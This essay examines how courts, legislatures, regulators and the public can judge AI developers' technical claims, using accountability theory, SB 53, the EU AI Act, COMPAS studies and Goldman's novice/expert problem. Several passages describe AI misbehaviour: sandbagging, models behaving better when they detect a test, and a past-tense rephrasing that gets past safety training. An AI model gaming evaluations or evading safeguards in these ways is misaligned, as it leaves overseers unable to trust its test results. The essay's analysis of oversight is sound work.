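# Expertise asymmetry between AI developers and the bodies that hold them to account

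## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

An expertise asymmetry exists when an AI developer can assess the technical content of its own statements about a system it built, but the body judging those statements cannot, even with access to every document. Courts, legislatures, regulators and the general public all have some standing to demand explanations from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but few people in these bodies have ever trained a model or designed a test for one. The question is how such a body can fairly judge an explanation whose technical merits it cannot check for itself.

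Judges who are not doctors decide medical cases, so holding experts to account without sharing their expertise is not a new problem. It is harder with AI because the science of testing these systems is young and the developers being judged hold most of the evidence.

### Models, tests and risk reports

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, while a narrow system might only read X-rays. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and California's lawmakers based theirs on computing power. SB 53 (2025), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). This threshold is easy to state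 but may become outdated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Some evaluations, called benchmarks, have fixed questions and a score, like an exam. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model do something it should not.

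In a risk report, a developer assesses in writing the dangers of its own models and the safeguards against them. SB 53 comes close to requiring one. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

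Developers hold most of the evidence largely because they produce it. They know what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues find that much of this stays undisclosed. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but withholding information can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Outside scientists can't simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

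### Information, debate and judgment

The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. Many writers on algorithms use this definition, with the developer as the actor. The developer's account is what it tells the forum, together with its reasons and evidence.

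Bovens divides the process into three stages. In the information stage, the actor reports what it did and, especially after a failure, why. In the debate stage, the forum questions the actor and challenges the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. In the judgment stage, the forum approves or condemns the conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens thinks it should, since without that possibility an actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can include rewards. Someone other than the forum can also impose them. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually has to rely on parliament to apply pressure.

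Under this definition, accountability requires more than transparency. A developer that posts a 200-page risk report on its website has been transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the report and its answers can have consequences. The obligation to report can be informal or self-imposed, so a voluntary report may still qualify if those conditions hold.

Bovens had public officials in mind, so the scheme needs some care when applied to AI companies. It treats accountability as a review of past conduct, but much of what developers are asked about is in the future, such as what a model will do once millions of people have it. The scheme can still apply if the conduct under review is the testing and the decision to release, both of which are over by the time the forum meets.

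A forum needs technical knowledge at every stage. In the information stage, it has to know what to ask for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the inspection of general-purpose models in the European Union, requires any decision demanding access to a model to specify the technical means, tools and components the developer must provide. The Commission therefore has to decide before inspecting the model whether it needs only an interface for sending the model questions, or also the source code and the weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds). In the debate stage, the forum has to test the answers it gets. In the judgment stage, it has to choose a fitting consequence, which means predicting what a fine, a new safeguard or a ban would do.

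Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's three conditions to several existing arrangements and rated the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices "strong" on accountability. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025, and most are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess. Rost rated American courts' use of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, lower, as "strained". Anyone with statistical training could understand how the program works, but its owner's trade-secret claims block the information stage, so the courts lack access rather than skill. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost concedes that the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

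### Four forums

Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. The forums that matter most for AI developers are legislatures, courts, regulators and the public. They want different information and apply different standards, so an account that satisfies one can fail to satisfy another.

A court decides whether conduct met a legal standard. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because statutes and precedents define the standard. Courts can award compensation, impose fines and, in criminal cases, punish. People harmed by an AI system can already sue under ordinary tort or contract law. Bengio and colleagues consider it unsettled how well those rules fit, because a harm is hard to trace to one design choice and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the businesses that build on it and the users.

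Legislatures can call witnesses and question them about almost anything. A parliament can remove a minister but not a chief executive, and its main instrument against a company is new law. In California, for example, lawmakers found that developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, judged that some of this reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, and made it compulsory through SB 53. The legislature itself will receive fairly little information under the law, only a yearly report on serious incidents, anonymised and aggregated, from January 2027.

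The regulator has the widest powers of inspection, at least on paper. In the European Union the regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its powers as a ladder. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a risk on a European scale, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself or the Commission to appoint independent experts to do it. A developer that refuses access can be fined. Article 93 lets the Commission call for safeguards or for the model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach, and in urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on an initial finding of a breach. An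 annotated edition of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, dates the new power to test from 2 August 2026.

A regulator can have legal powers of this kind and still lack the skill to use them. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites Alex Engler, writing for the Brookings Institution, as judging that many agencies lacked both the technical ability to audit algorithms and the authority to subpoena the relevant material.

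The public is hard to classify as a forum. It can ask developers anything, through journalists, campaigns and complaints, and it can impose bad publicity, lost business and pressure on politicians, but developers are not obliged to reply. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) treats people who publicly contest an AI system as claiming the standing of a forum, and lists the responses open to those in power: complying, negotiating a partial change, deflecting responsibility or refusing outright. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead places the public beside the regulator as a third party, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. Bovens left it as an empirical question whether public panels and interest groups amount to full accountability, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction. The public probably counts as a forum only when its displeasure has consequences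 for the developer.

### One claim, followed through the stages

Suppose a developer about to release a model writes in its risk report, "Our tests show that this model cannot give serious help to an attacker." This claim is stronger than some that developers have actually made. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

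In the information stage, the forum must first find out what the sentence means. The attacker might be a teenager, a criminal gang or a state. "Serious help" needs a baseline, and some companies count only the risk a model adds to what existing models and tools already allow, so a very helpful model can still be rated low-risk. "Cannot" may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but refuses to use it. These call for different evidence, and a forum that does not know to ask may read a report about refusals as a report about ability. The forum would also want to know which version of the model the developer tested, what the tasks were, and what the model did in each.

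The debate stage then depends on technical judgments that the forum must either make itself or take from an intermediary, such as an auditor or adviser.

One question is whether the tests were hard enough. If the claim rests on refusals, the result is only as reliable as the attempts to break them were thorough. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training. If the claim rests on lack of skill, the test must have measured the right skill, and many benchmarks do not. The damaging errors are those that understate the model's ability. For example, a test might record a failure because the model could not complete an entire break-in alone, when a human attacker would only have wanted help with one difficult step. Another frequent flaw, the multiple-choice question that a model can answer by a shortcut,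 does little damage to this claim because it inflates scores and would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

The forum also has to judge whether a test score reflects the model's full ability. Experimenters have observed models scoring lower under evaluation than they do elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Testers can also lower a score, without acting in bad faith, by giving the model poor tools or too little computing power. The forum can't tell from the score alone which of these lowered it, so it has to ask how the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability.

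Even if the tests were hard and the model tried, the conclusion may not follow, because the developer ran a finite number of tests and "cannot" covers every user and every method. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The study had nothing to do with attackers, but it is a direct reason not to infer a model's behaviour in the world from its test scores. The invented developer's tests could support the more modest claim that "using these methods, we did not manage to get serious help out of this model." The developer may know no more than the forum about whether someone else could.

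If the forum concludes that the tests were too weak to support the claim, it has learned that nobody has shown the model to be safe, not that the model is dangerous. What should happen next depends on who is judging. A Californian court applying SB 53 would ask whether the statement was materially false or misleading, and would have to excuse it if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. What was reasonable depends on what a competent tester would have done at the time, which is another technical question. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company liable to it.

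The European Commission would be asking more about the model than about the sentence. It could call for a recall, which would be costly and perhaps needless if the model is harmless, or for a new safeguard against misuse by attackers. The safeguard seems the moderate choice, but somebody then has to establish that it works, and the evidence will be another set of tests, quite possibly run by the same developer.

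## Lack of expertise, secrecy and shared ignorance told apart

A forum may be unable to judge a developer's account because it lacks the skill, because it lacks the documents, or because nobody can yet answer the question it is asking. To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether the forum could judge the account if the developer disclosed everything.

If the forum could judge the developer's account once it had the relevant material, its only problem is an access gap, and an order to hand over the material would close it. If the forum still couldn't judge the account but the developer can, there is an expertise asymmetry. If neither can judge it, they share the same ignorance, however much more the developer knows about everything else.

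"Everything" has to include the model, the test records and a chance to question the developer's staff. "The forum" has to mean the forum with its current staff, since almost any body could judge almost anything if it hired enough engineers.

The test applies to individual claims, and one sentence in a risk report can contain several. Suppose a report says that a model "cannot give serious help to an attacker". Anyone could read which version of the model the developer tested, so if the forum doesn't know, it lacks access. Judging whether the testers gave the model good enough tools takes expertise. Possibly nobody knows whether an untried method would get the model to help.

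A body that holds a developer to account can't always tell on its own whether nobody knows the answer to a question, the developer knows but won't share it, or the developer knows but the body wouldn't understand it. These can look much the same from outside, and a developer with something to hide has a reason to claim that nobody knows. Telling them apart takes someone who understands the field, so a body without that expertise may also fail to notice that information is being withheld.

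### Developer, forum and system

People who talk about "the knowledge gap" in AI often treat three different gaps as one. The first is between developer and forum, when the company's staff understand the model better than the judge or regulator does. The second is between forum and system, when the forum can't work out for itself what the model does and why. The third is between developer and system, when the company's own staff can't work this out.

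Expertise asymmetry is the gap in expertise between a developer and the body that holds it to account. Lending engineers to a regulator narrows this gap, but can at most bring the regulator level with the developer. If the developer's engineers cannot explain why the model behaves as it does, equally good engineers at the regulator probably can't either. The regulator is at no disadvantage on points that the developer doesn't understand, so the developer's ignorance is not a reason to think that regulators have no chance of holding it to account. Hiring people who used to build such models also doesn't guarantee that a regulator understands the models.

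### Burrell's and Rost's forms of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Secrecy produces an access gap, and technical illiteracy produces an expertise asymmetry. The opacity of the algorithms themselves is close to shared ignorance, though the people who built a system may still understand it better than others do.

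Rost expands Burrell's scheme to six forms, each illustrated by an arrangement for governing AI or a proposed model for one.

| Form of opacity | Where it comes from | Rost's example | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company withholds information that outsiders could understand | COMPAS, the sentencing tool | Yes |
| Complexity | There is more material than the institution can review | AI medical devices under the US Food and Drug Administration | Partly |
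| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications, without a legislature's mandate | Standards under the EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | The field has no equivalent of the checks that work elsewhere | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects a test and changes its behaviour | Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute | No |
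| Self-referential | The developer sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results | Voluntary commitments by leading developers | No |

Rost separates the first four forms from the last two. In the first four, the thing under scrutiny is passive, so changing what overseers receive changes what they can see. In the last two, transparency no longer works as a remedy, because the system responds strategically or the developer controls both the disclosure and its interpretation.

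Epistemic opacity doesn't fit this distinction well. Rost's text treats it as curable by disclosure, but Rost's summary table classifies it as not curable that way. The table seems right. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while a test of an AI model can show that an ability is present but can't prove that it is absent. This would be true even if models never adapted. So disclosure can fail either because the system adapts or because the decisive evidence doesn't exist.

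Self-referential opacity is a different problem again, because the developer does not have to answer to any outside body. If a regulator took over oversight, it would still need enough access and skill to do the job.

A more serious difficulty is that Rost divides Burrell's category of technical illiteracy between complexity and epistemic opacity. This leaves no clear category for the case where the developer has handed over the evidence but the reader lacks the training to use it, which is the central one for a court or legislature judging an AI developer.

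### Whether hired experts would be enough

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that disclosure eventually fails for lack of "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. Theories of delegation usually treat information asymmetry as a disclosure problem because they assume that the person who delegates a task could understand the agent's conduct once informed of it. Without comparability, Rost argues, the overseer may be unable to process what it receives, and the gap keeps widening because the system improves while the overseer's abilities stay roughly the same.

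The same paper distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people lack the tools to read its reasoning, a problem engineers may be able to fix. It is incomprehensible if no human could follow its reasoning even with full access. By contrast, a judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it.

An obvious objection is that a forum can hire experts. A legislature that can't read test records can employ someone who can, which would seem to address both a lack of information and a lack of understanding. Rost's own discussion of central banks supports the objection. Legislators with staff economists can check whether a bank is meeting its inflation target and evaluate what its officials tell them, even though nobody expects the legislators to be economists themselves.

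Rost's answer draws on the philosophers John Hardwig and Alvin Goldman, who held that outsiders can reasonably rely on experts they cannot check, because those experts belong to a community whose members argue, cross-examine each other and build up track records. Rost says that a frontier AI system has no such community of peers, and that its track record comes largely from tests it can learn to game.

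This answer treats the AI system as the expert the forum has to trust, but a forum judging a developer's account mostly deals with the developer's staff, who have peers at rival companies, in universities and in government institutes. The forum can hire such peers to make up for its lack of expertise, at least on claims the staff can assess themselves, though it must still decide whom to hire and whether to believe them. Hiring them can't give the forum a better understanding of the system than the best human specialists have.

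Rost is right that the two problems differ, but the distinction applies to fewer questions than Rost's broad statements about frontier AI suggest. It also leaves out the ordinary case between them, in which disclosure is enough for a trained reader but useless to a lay one. Rost's strongest conclusions concern a hypothetical superintelligent system with powers of government. Rost accepts that justifying such a system's decisions to citizens would become a solvable problem if its reasoning turned out to be merely opaque.

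### Talking about the work and doing it

Which experts a forum needs depends on what it wants them to do. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) bases its theory of expertise on the distinction between contributory and interactional expertise. Contributory expertise, as American Scientist (2008) summarises it, is enough skill and tacit knowledge to take full part in an activity, such as running experiments in a specialised science. Interactional expertise is enough command of a field's language to discuss it competently with specialists, without being able to do the work.

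The sociologist Harry Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending a long time among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Physics World's *spot the physicist* describes the test Collins and Evans proposed for it, an imitation game in which a real expert questions a group that includes a sociologist. If the expert can't pick out the sociologist, the sociologist has interactional expertise.

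Much of what forums do is closer to reviewing than to research, which is encouraging for them. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) class peer reviewers and scientific committee members as mainly interactional experts, though they admit the boundary is unsettled because reviewers plainly contribute to a field.

In the information stage of accountability, interactional expertise is mostly enough for a forum to know which records to ask for. Deciding which fields matter is harder. After the Chernobyl disaster, scientists treated the contamination of sheep in Cumbria, in the north of England, as a question about isotopes, soils and vegetation, and overlooked what the farmers knew about managing sheep. Collins and colleagues would leave this choice to specialists together with well-informed social scientists. A forum examining a claim about biological weapons, for example,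 would need both someone who has worked in a biology laboratory and someone who has tested models.

Interactional expertise is also very useful in the debate stage, where it lets a forum notice an evasive answer or a conclusion that doesn't follow. It is no longer enough when the answer depends on hands-on experience. Someone who has never tried to elicit capabilities from a model would find it very hard to judge whether a better set-up would have elicited more, so here the forum needs contributory expertise, either its own or an intermediary's. Rost thinks that AI governance currently relies on interactional expertise, and that this starts to become insufficient towards the adversarial end of the scale.

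Part of the judgment stage does not depend on expertise. Collins and colleagues distinguish a technical phase, which produces knowledge about the world, from a political phase, which settles preferences and priorities and in which experts have no special standing. How much risk the public should accept from a model is a political question. Policy-makers may reject expert advice, but they must not misrepresent how strongly experts agree on it. Rost points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. Choosing between a shutdown and a milder safeguard, however, still takes technical advice.

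### A secret tool that is probably simple

The company equivant does not publish the method behind COMPAS, its tool for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff collect answers to 137 questions about the defendant, and two models turn them into scores from 1 to 10, one for violent reoffending and one for reoffending in general. A score of 8 or more counts as high risk. Rost describes COMPAS as opaque but not incomprehensible. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult it, with warnings, despite the secrecy.

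Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with untrained people. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, with details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula with only two inputs, age and previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

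Holsinger, Lowenkamp and other specialists in risk assessment objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), pointing out that COMPAS had outperformed the participants by a statistically significant margin. They also argued that the participants had unfair help, because they saw only facts relevant to risk and learned after every guess whether it was right, which judges almost never do. Dressel and Farid disagreed, telling Scientific American that people who use such tools at work have more relevant experience than the study's volunteers.

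*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) then tested the objection on 645 new participants. With the original data, the results were nearly the same as before, at 64% accuracy for people with feedback and 65% for COMPAS. When the task was to predict rearrest for violent crime, COMPAS scored 89%, people with feedback 83% and people without it 60%. But only 11% of cases led to such a rearrest, so predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have done about as well as COMPAS. Ranking people by risk is a better comparison. In records from another state, with fuller information and a different tool, the half of offenders whom participants thought riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, compared with 74% for the half the tool ranked riskiest. The claim that such tools are no better than untrained people therefore holds under Dressel and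 Farid's conditions but not in general.

None of these researchers needed the secret formula, because later arrests are on record and anyone with the data can compare them with the scores. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from explaining why a particular defendant got an 8, and it leaves basic facts in dispute. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that most of the 137 inputs play no part in the risk score, and *Psychological AI* notes that outsiders don't know whether the formula is even linear. Disclosure would settle both points quickly, but a judge would still want a statistician's help in deciding which of these studies to believe. COMPAS is therefore mainly a case of restricted access, with a modest asymmetry in expertise.

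### An open model that nobody can fully interpret

If a developer published a large language model's weights, code, training data and test records, a court could download the model and still learn nothing from it. A competent outsider could rerun the developer's tests and try new ones, so for the test results the court faces an expertise asymmetry, which it could fix by hiring such a person. Real releases often leave out the training data, and whatever the developer leaves out is an access gap.

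Hiring helps much less if the court wants to know why the model gave a certain answer. Rost notes that interpretability methods, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, now work on models of commercial size, but they identify individual features and don't explain decisions. The developer has the same difficulty, so this is shared ignorance, though better tools may reduce it.

A forum can still hold a developer to account for what it did without that knowledge. It can ask whether the developer admitted what it didn't know, and why it thought release was reasonable anyway. If the developer instead confidently explains the model's reasoning, the forum should ask what method produced the explanation, and have a specialist check whether that method justifies the confidence.

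### A model that behaves differently when tested

The third case is a model that recognises a test and behaves better in it than in ordinary use. Rost argues that even an evaluator with the weights and training logs might not be able to tell what such a model will do after release. The developer's own testers could get the same misleading scores, so much of this is shared ignorance too. But the developer may also have records of how the model behaves with real users. If it does and the forum doesn't, there is also an access gap, which disclosing the records would narrow.

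Rost predicts that this ability to adapt defeats disclosure more than capability as such does. On that view, overseers could govern a very powerful climate model through disclosure, but not a weaker system that responds strategically. The prediction is plausible, but Rost's stated reason, that disclosure "changes the behavior being disclosed", is too broad. Publishing a finished model's weights does not change how the model runs. Its behaviour changes in response to some cue in the test, and a later model could learn such cues from published descriptions of tests. Publication was the remedy for COMPAS, but for systems that adapt, outside evaluators need more access to the model and the developer's records, while the details of some tests may have to stay confidential.

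## How a non-expert can choose between experts

A forum that lacks expertise can hire some, but the experts it hears may disagree. Suppose a developer's head of testing tells a parliamentary committee that a new model cannot give serious help to an attacker, and an outside researcher replies that the tests were too weak to show this. Nobody on the committee can judge the tests. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem and asks whether people can have good reason to believe one expert over the other while remaining novices.

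A novice, in Goldman's sense, either has no opinions on the disputed subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them. Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind, which Goldman thinks goes too far. Jurors who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was present and has good eyesight. In the same way, a novice who can't follow an expert's reasons may have grounds for thinking the expert has good ones. Goldman looks for such grounds in the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

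### Arguments and rebuttals

Most of what an expert says in support of a conclusion is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice also can't tell how strongly it supports the conclusion, and so can rarely choose between experts by judging their arguments.

A non-expert can still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more, though Goldman treats this as inconclusive. Quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence, since coaching can produce them.

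At a committee hearing, a researcher might object that the testers gave the model too little computing power. If the developer's witness replies that they repeated the tests with ten times as much and got the same result, the members can tell that the witness has answered the objection, though they can't tell whether ten times was enough. They can also tell if the witness avoids the objection by talking about the company's commitment to safety.

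When a committee hears a developer's witness debate an outside researcher, the witness can always produce another detail, because the developer ran the tests and holds the records. The researcher can't rebut material the company has never shared. The witness may therefore win because of better access rather than better judgment. The committee would learn more from the debate if both experts had seen the same records.

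### When experts agree

The committee could ask more experts, but how strong their agreement is as evidence depends on how they reached it. Suppose the committee starts undecided about whether the tests are too weak, at odds of 1 to 1, and each expert is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. An expert is then four times as likely to call the tests too weak if they are (80%) as if they are adequate (20%). By Bayes's rule, the committee multiplies its odds by four when one expert calls the tests too weak, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that they are.

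For a second expert, the ratio that matters is:

P(second agrees, given that the first said it and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first said it and it is false)

The ratio is 4 again if the second expert judges independently, but it is 1 if the second repeats whatever the first says, because both probabilities are then 100%.

| Evidence that the tests were too weak | Ratio for the second expert | Odds | Probability |
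|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | – | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A second who only repeats the first | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A second who copies half the time and otherwise judges independently | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| A second who judges independently | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if it is just as likely when the first expert is wrong as when the first is right. This is true of someone who always agrees with the first expert, and also of someone who agrees 40% of the time. Goldman describes two ways agreement can add evidence. The second expert may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may have looked hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none.

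Counting experts can therefore give the wrong answer. If ten experts call the tests adequate but all of them are repeating one colleague, they count as one opinion. If each expert is right 80% of the time, and the tests were equally likely to be adequate or too weak to begin with, two independent experts who disagree outweigh that opinion by 4 to 1. That leaves an 80% chance that the tests were too weak.

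Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this discounting is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic above also makes a big assumption by treating the first expert's 80% reliability as known. If the committee doesn't know the expert's reliability, a careful person's choice to follow that expert is some evidence that the expert is reliable. The discount is safest when the followers had little basis for their choice.

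Experts on frontier models are often less independent than they look. Several outside researchers may read the same risk report, rely on the same benchmarks and have the same limited access to the model. If the developer's scores are wrong because the model behaved differently when tested, everyone who relies on those scores will repeat the error. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that novices could presume independence until they had evidence against it, but Goldman answered that people in one field very often share influences. A committee could ask each additional expert, "If the first expert were wrong, how would you have found out?" An expert who had run new tests on the model could answer much better than one who had only read the report.

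### Credentials and the coin toss

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a university awards doctorates to people who have mastered the methods and facts that its examiners accept. Credentials are a rough guide to expertise in frontier AI. A doctorate in machine learning is evidence that someone can build models, but not that they can judge whether a test for dangerous abilities was hard enough. Experience of testing the leading models is a more relevant credential, and many people gained it by working for a developer.

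The legal scholar Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that a lay judge who has to rely on signs like these may be choosing arbitrarily. *Expertise on Trial* (2018), an article on scientific evidence in American courts, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A verdict that depends on a scientific fact is legitimate only if the court had a non-arbitrary basis for finding that fact. Brewer calls this requirement "intellectual due process". A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red would violate it, even if the coin happened to be right.
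2. Non-experts can't judge the substance of the experts' arguments, so second-guessing them is no solution.
3. Non-experts can look for general faults such as self-contradiction, but they will notice only a small share of them.
4. A persuasive demeanour has no particular connection with being right.
5. Credentials help only those who know which credentials count. Finding that out takes other experts, whose own credentials need checking, and so on. Opposing experts also often have equally good ones.
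6. So when sincere experts with roughly equal credentials disagree, a non-expert will on average do no better than a coin toss, and the resulting verdict is not legitimate.

In practice, people stop the regress in the fifth step by relying on conventional markers such as prestigious journals and university posts. Evenly matched credentials are a more serious problem, which a committee will often face when it hears two well-qualified AI researchers.

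The sixth step is still too strong. If laypeople notice even a few faults in reasoning, they should choose correctly slightly more often than chance over many cases, provided their other methods don't mislead them. The list of methods also leaves out some of Goldman's evidence, including independent tests by other experts. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the choice is arbitrary when none of these signs separates the two experts, but that is still a problem for a forum whose decision affects millions of users.

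Brewer's remedy was for one person to have both legal authority and scientific training, and so wear "two hats". In a dispute about AI tests, general scientific training would help with the statistics but couldn't replace experience of testing models.

### Interests and biases

Brewer's conclusion applies to sincere experts, but sincere people can be biased. Goldman argues that a novice who has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no such evidence for the other, and nothing else to go on should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a reason for a novice to ask who paid for a study, but it doesn't show that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies might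 sponsor research mainly on drugs they expect to do well.

With frontier AI, knowing the experts' interests often doesn't help a non-expert choose between them. Many experts work for developers, and others are funded by people with a stake in those companies. Critics can have interests too. A rival company gains if a competitor's model looks unsafe, and a campaign group that raises money by warning about AI has a reason to find dangers. When both experts have something to gain, the committee has to compare the size and direction of their interests. A developer's employee who testifies that the company's tests were inadequate deserves particular attention, because the testimony goes against the employee's financial interest.

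Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because a novice can't escape it by consulting more people in that field. For example, researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence. In AI, a developer seeking investment and a researcher seeking funds to study dangers could both benefit if people believe the latest models are extraordinarily powerful. Their agreement on that point would then be weaker evidence than it seems, though they could still be right.

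Philosophers have mostly treated unequal expertise and conflicting incentives as separate problems. *Living with Ignorance* describes the combination as neglected and gives manufacturers and their potential customers as an example. An AI developer answering to a regulator is in much the same position as the manufacturer.

### Track records and fields with no outside test

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can judge some of these records without being experts themselves, because a statement that only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such questions right, especially ones with many possible answers, is probably not guessing.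 Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others, so Brewer's regress can end with them.

Some claims about AI can build up a track record. If a developer says that a safeguard will hold and someone publishes a way around it a week later, a layperson can often see that the claim failed. Success is harder to observe. A safeguard may appear to hold because nobody skilled has attacked it, or because those who broke it kept quiet.

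Track records barely help a non-expert choose between experts on catastrophic risk. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. After ten years without a catastrophe, a committee that began with no preference should give the second expert only about a 52% chance of being the right one.

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) examines fields that have no test outsiders can use. Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if the average adult can recognise its successes. A mechanic's customer can tell that the car now starts, and air passengers know that planes rarely crash. In a "subtle" field such as number theory, outsiders can't tell good work from bad, but they may be able to check a subtle field through an obvious one that depends on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, for example, and anyone can see that reactors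 work. A subtle field with no connection to any obvious field is a "cognitive island", where only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen's most plausible examples are morality and aesthetics.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless because only people who don't need their advice can identify them. Nguyen replies that this ignores people with some knowledge, who need advice but can still recognise that an adviser keeps producing better arguments, or trust a friend on an unfamiliar question because the friend has been sound on familiar ones. But such people choose advisers according to their own understanding. If it is flawed, they may pick bad advisers who reinforce the flaws, even though nobody has been lazy or dishonest. People with different views will also choose different experts, so they can't settle a dispute by appealing to experts both sides accept.

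A non-expert can judge fairly easily how well a company builds AI models, since anyone can see whether a program written by a model runs. Its skill at predicting how a model could cause harm is much harder to judge, and a company can be very good at building models but poor at predicting their harms. A developer's impressive products therefore give a committee evidence of its engineering skill, but much less evidence that its risk report is right. Some safety claims are linked to fields with better tests, so AI safety is probably not completely isolated. A claim about hacking, for instance, connects to computer security, where a successful break-in is plain to see.

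A better comparison may be what Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp", a field whose tests and connections exist but are hard for outsiders to use, such as high finance before the mortgage crash. His warning about disputes also applies to public forums. Unlike a private customer, who only has to satisfy themselves, a regulator has to defend its choice of expert to both the developer and the developer's critics, who may reject each other's experts.

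### Public signs of trustworthiness

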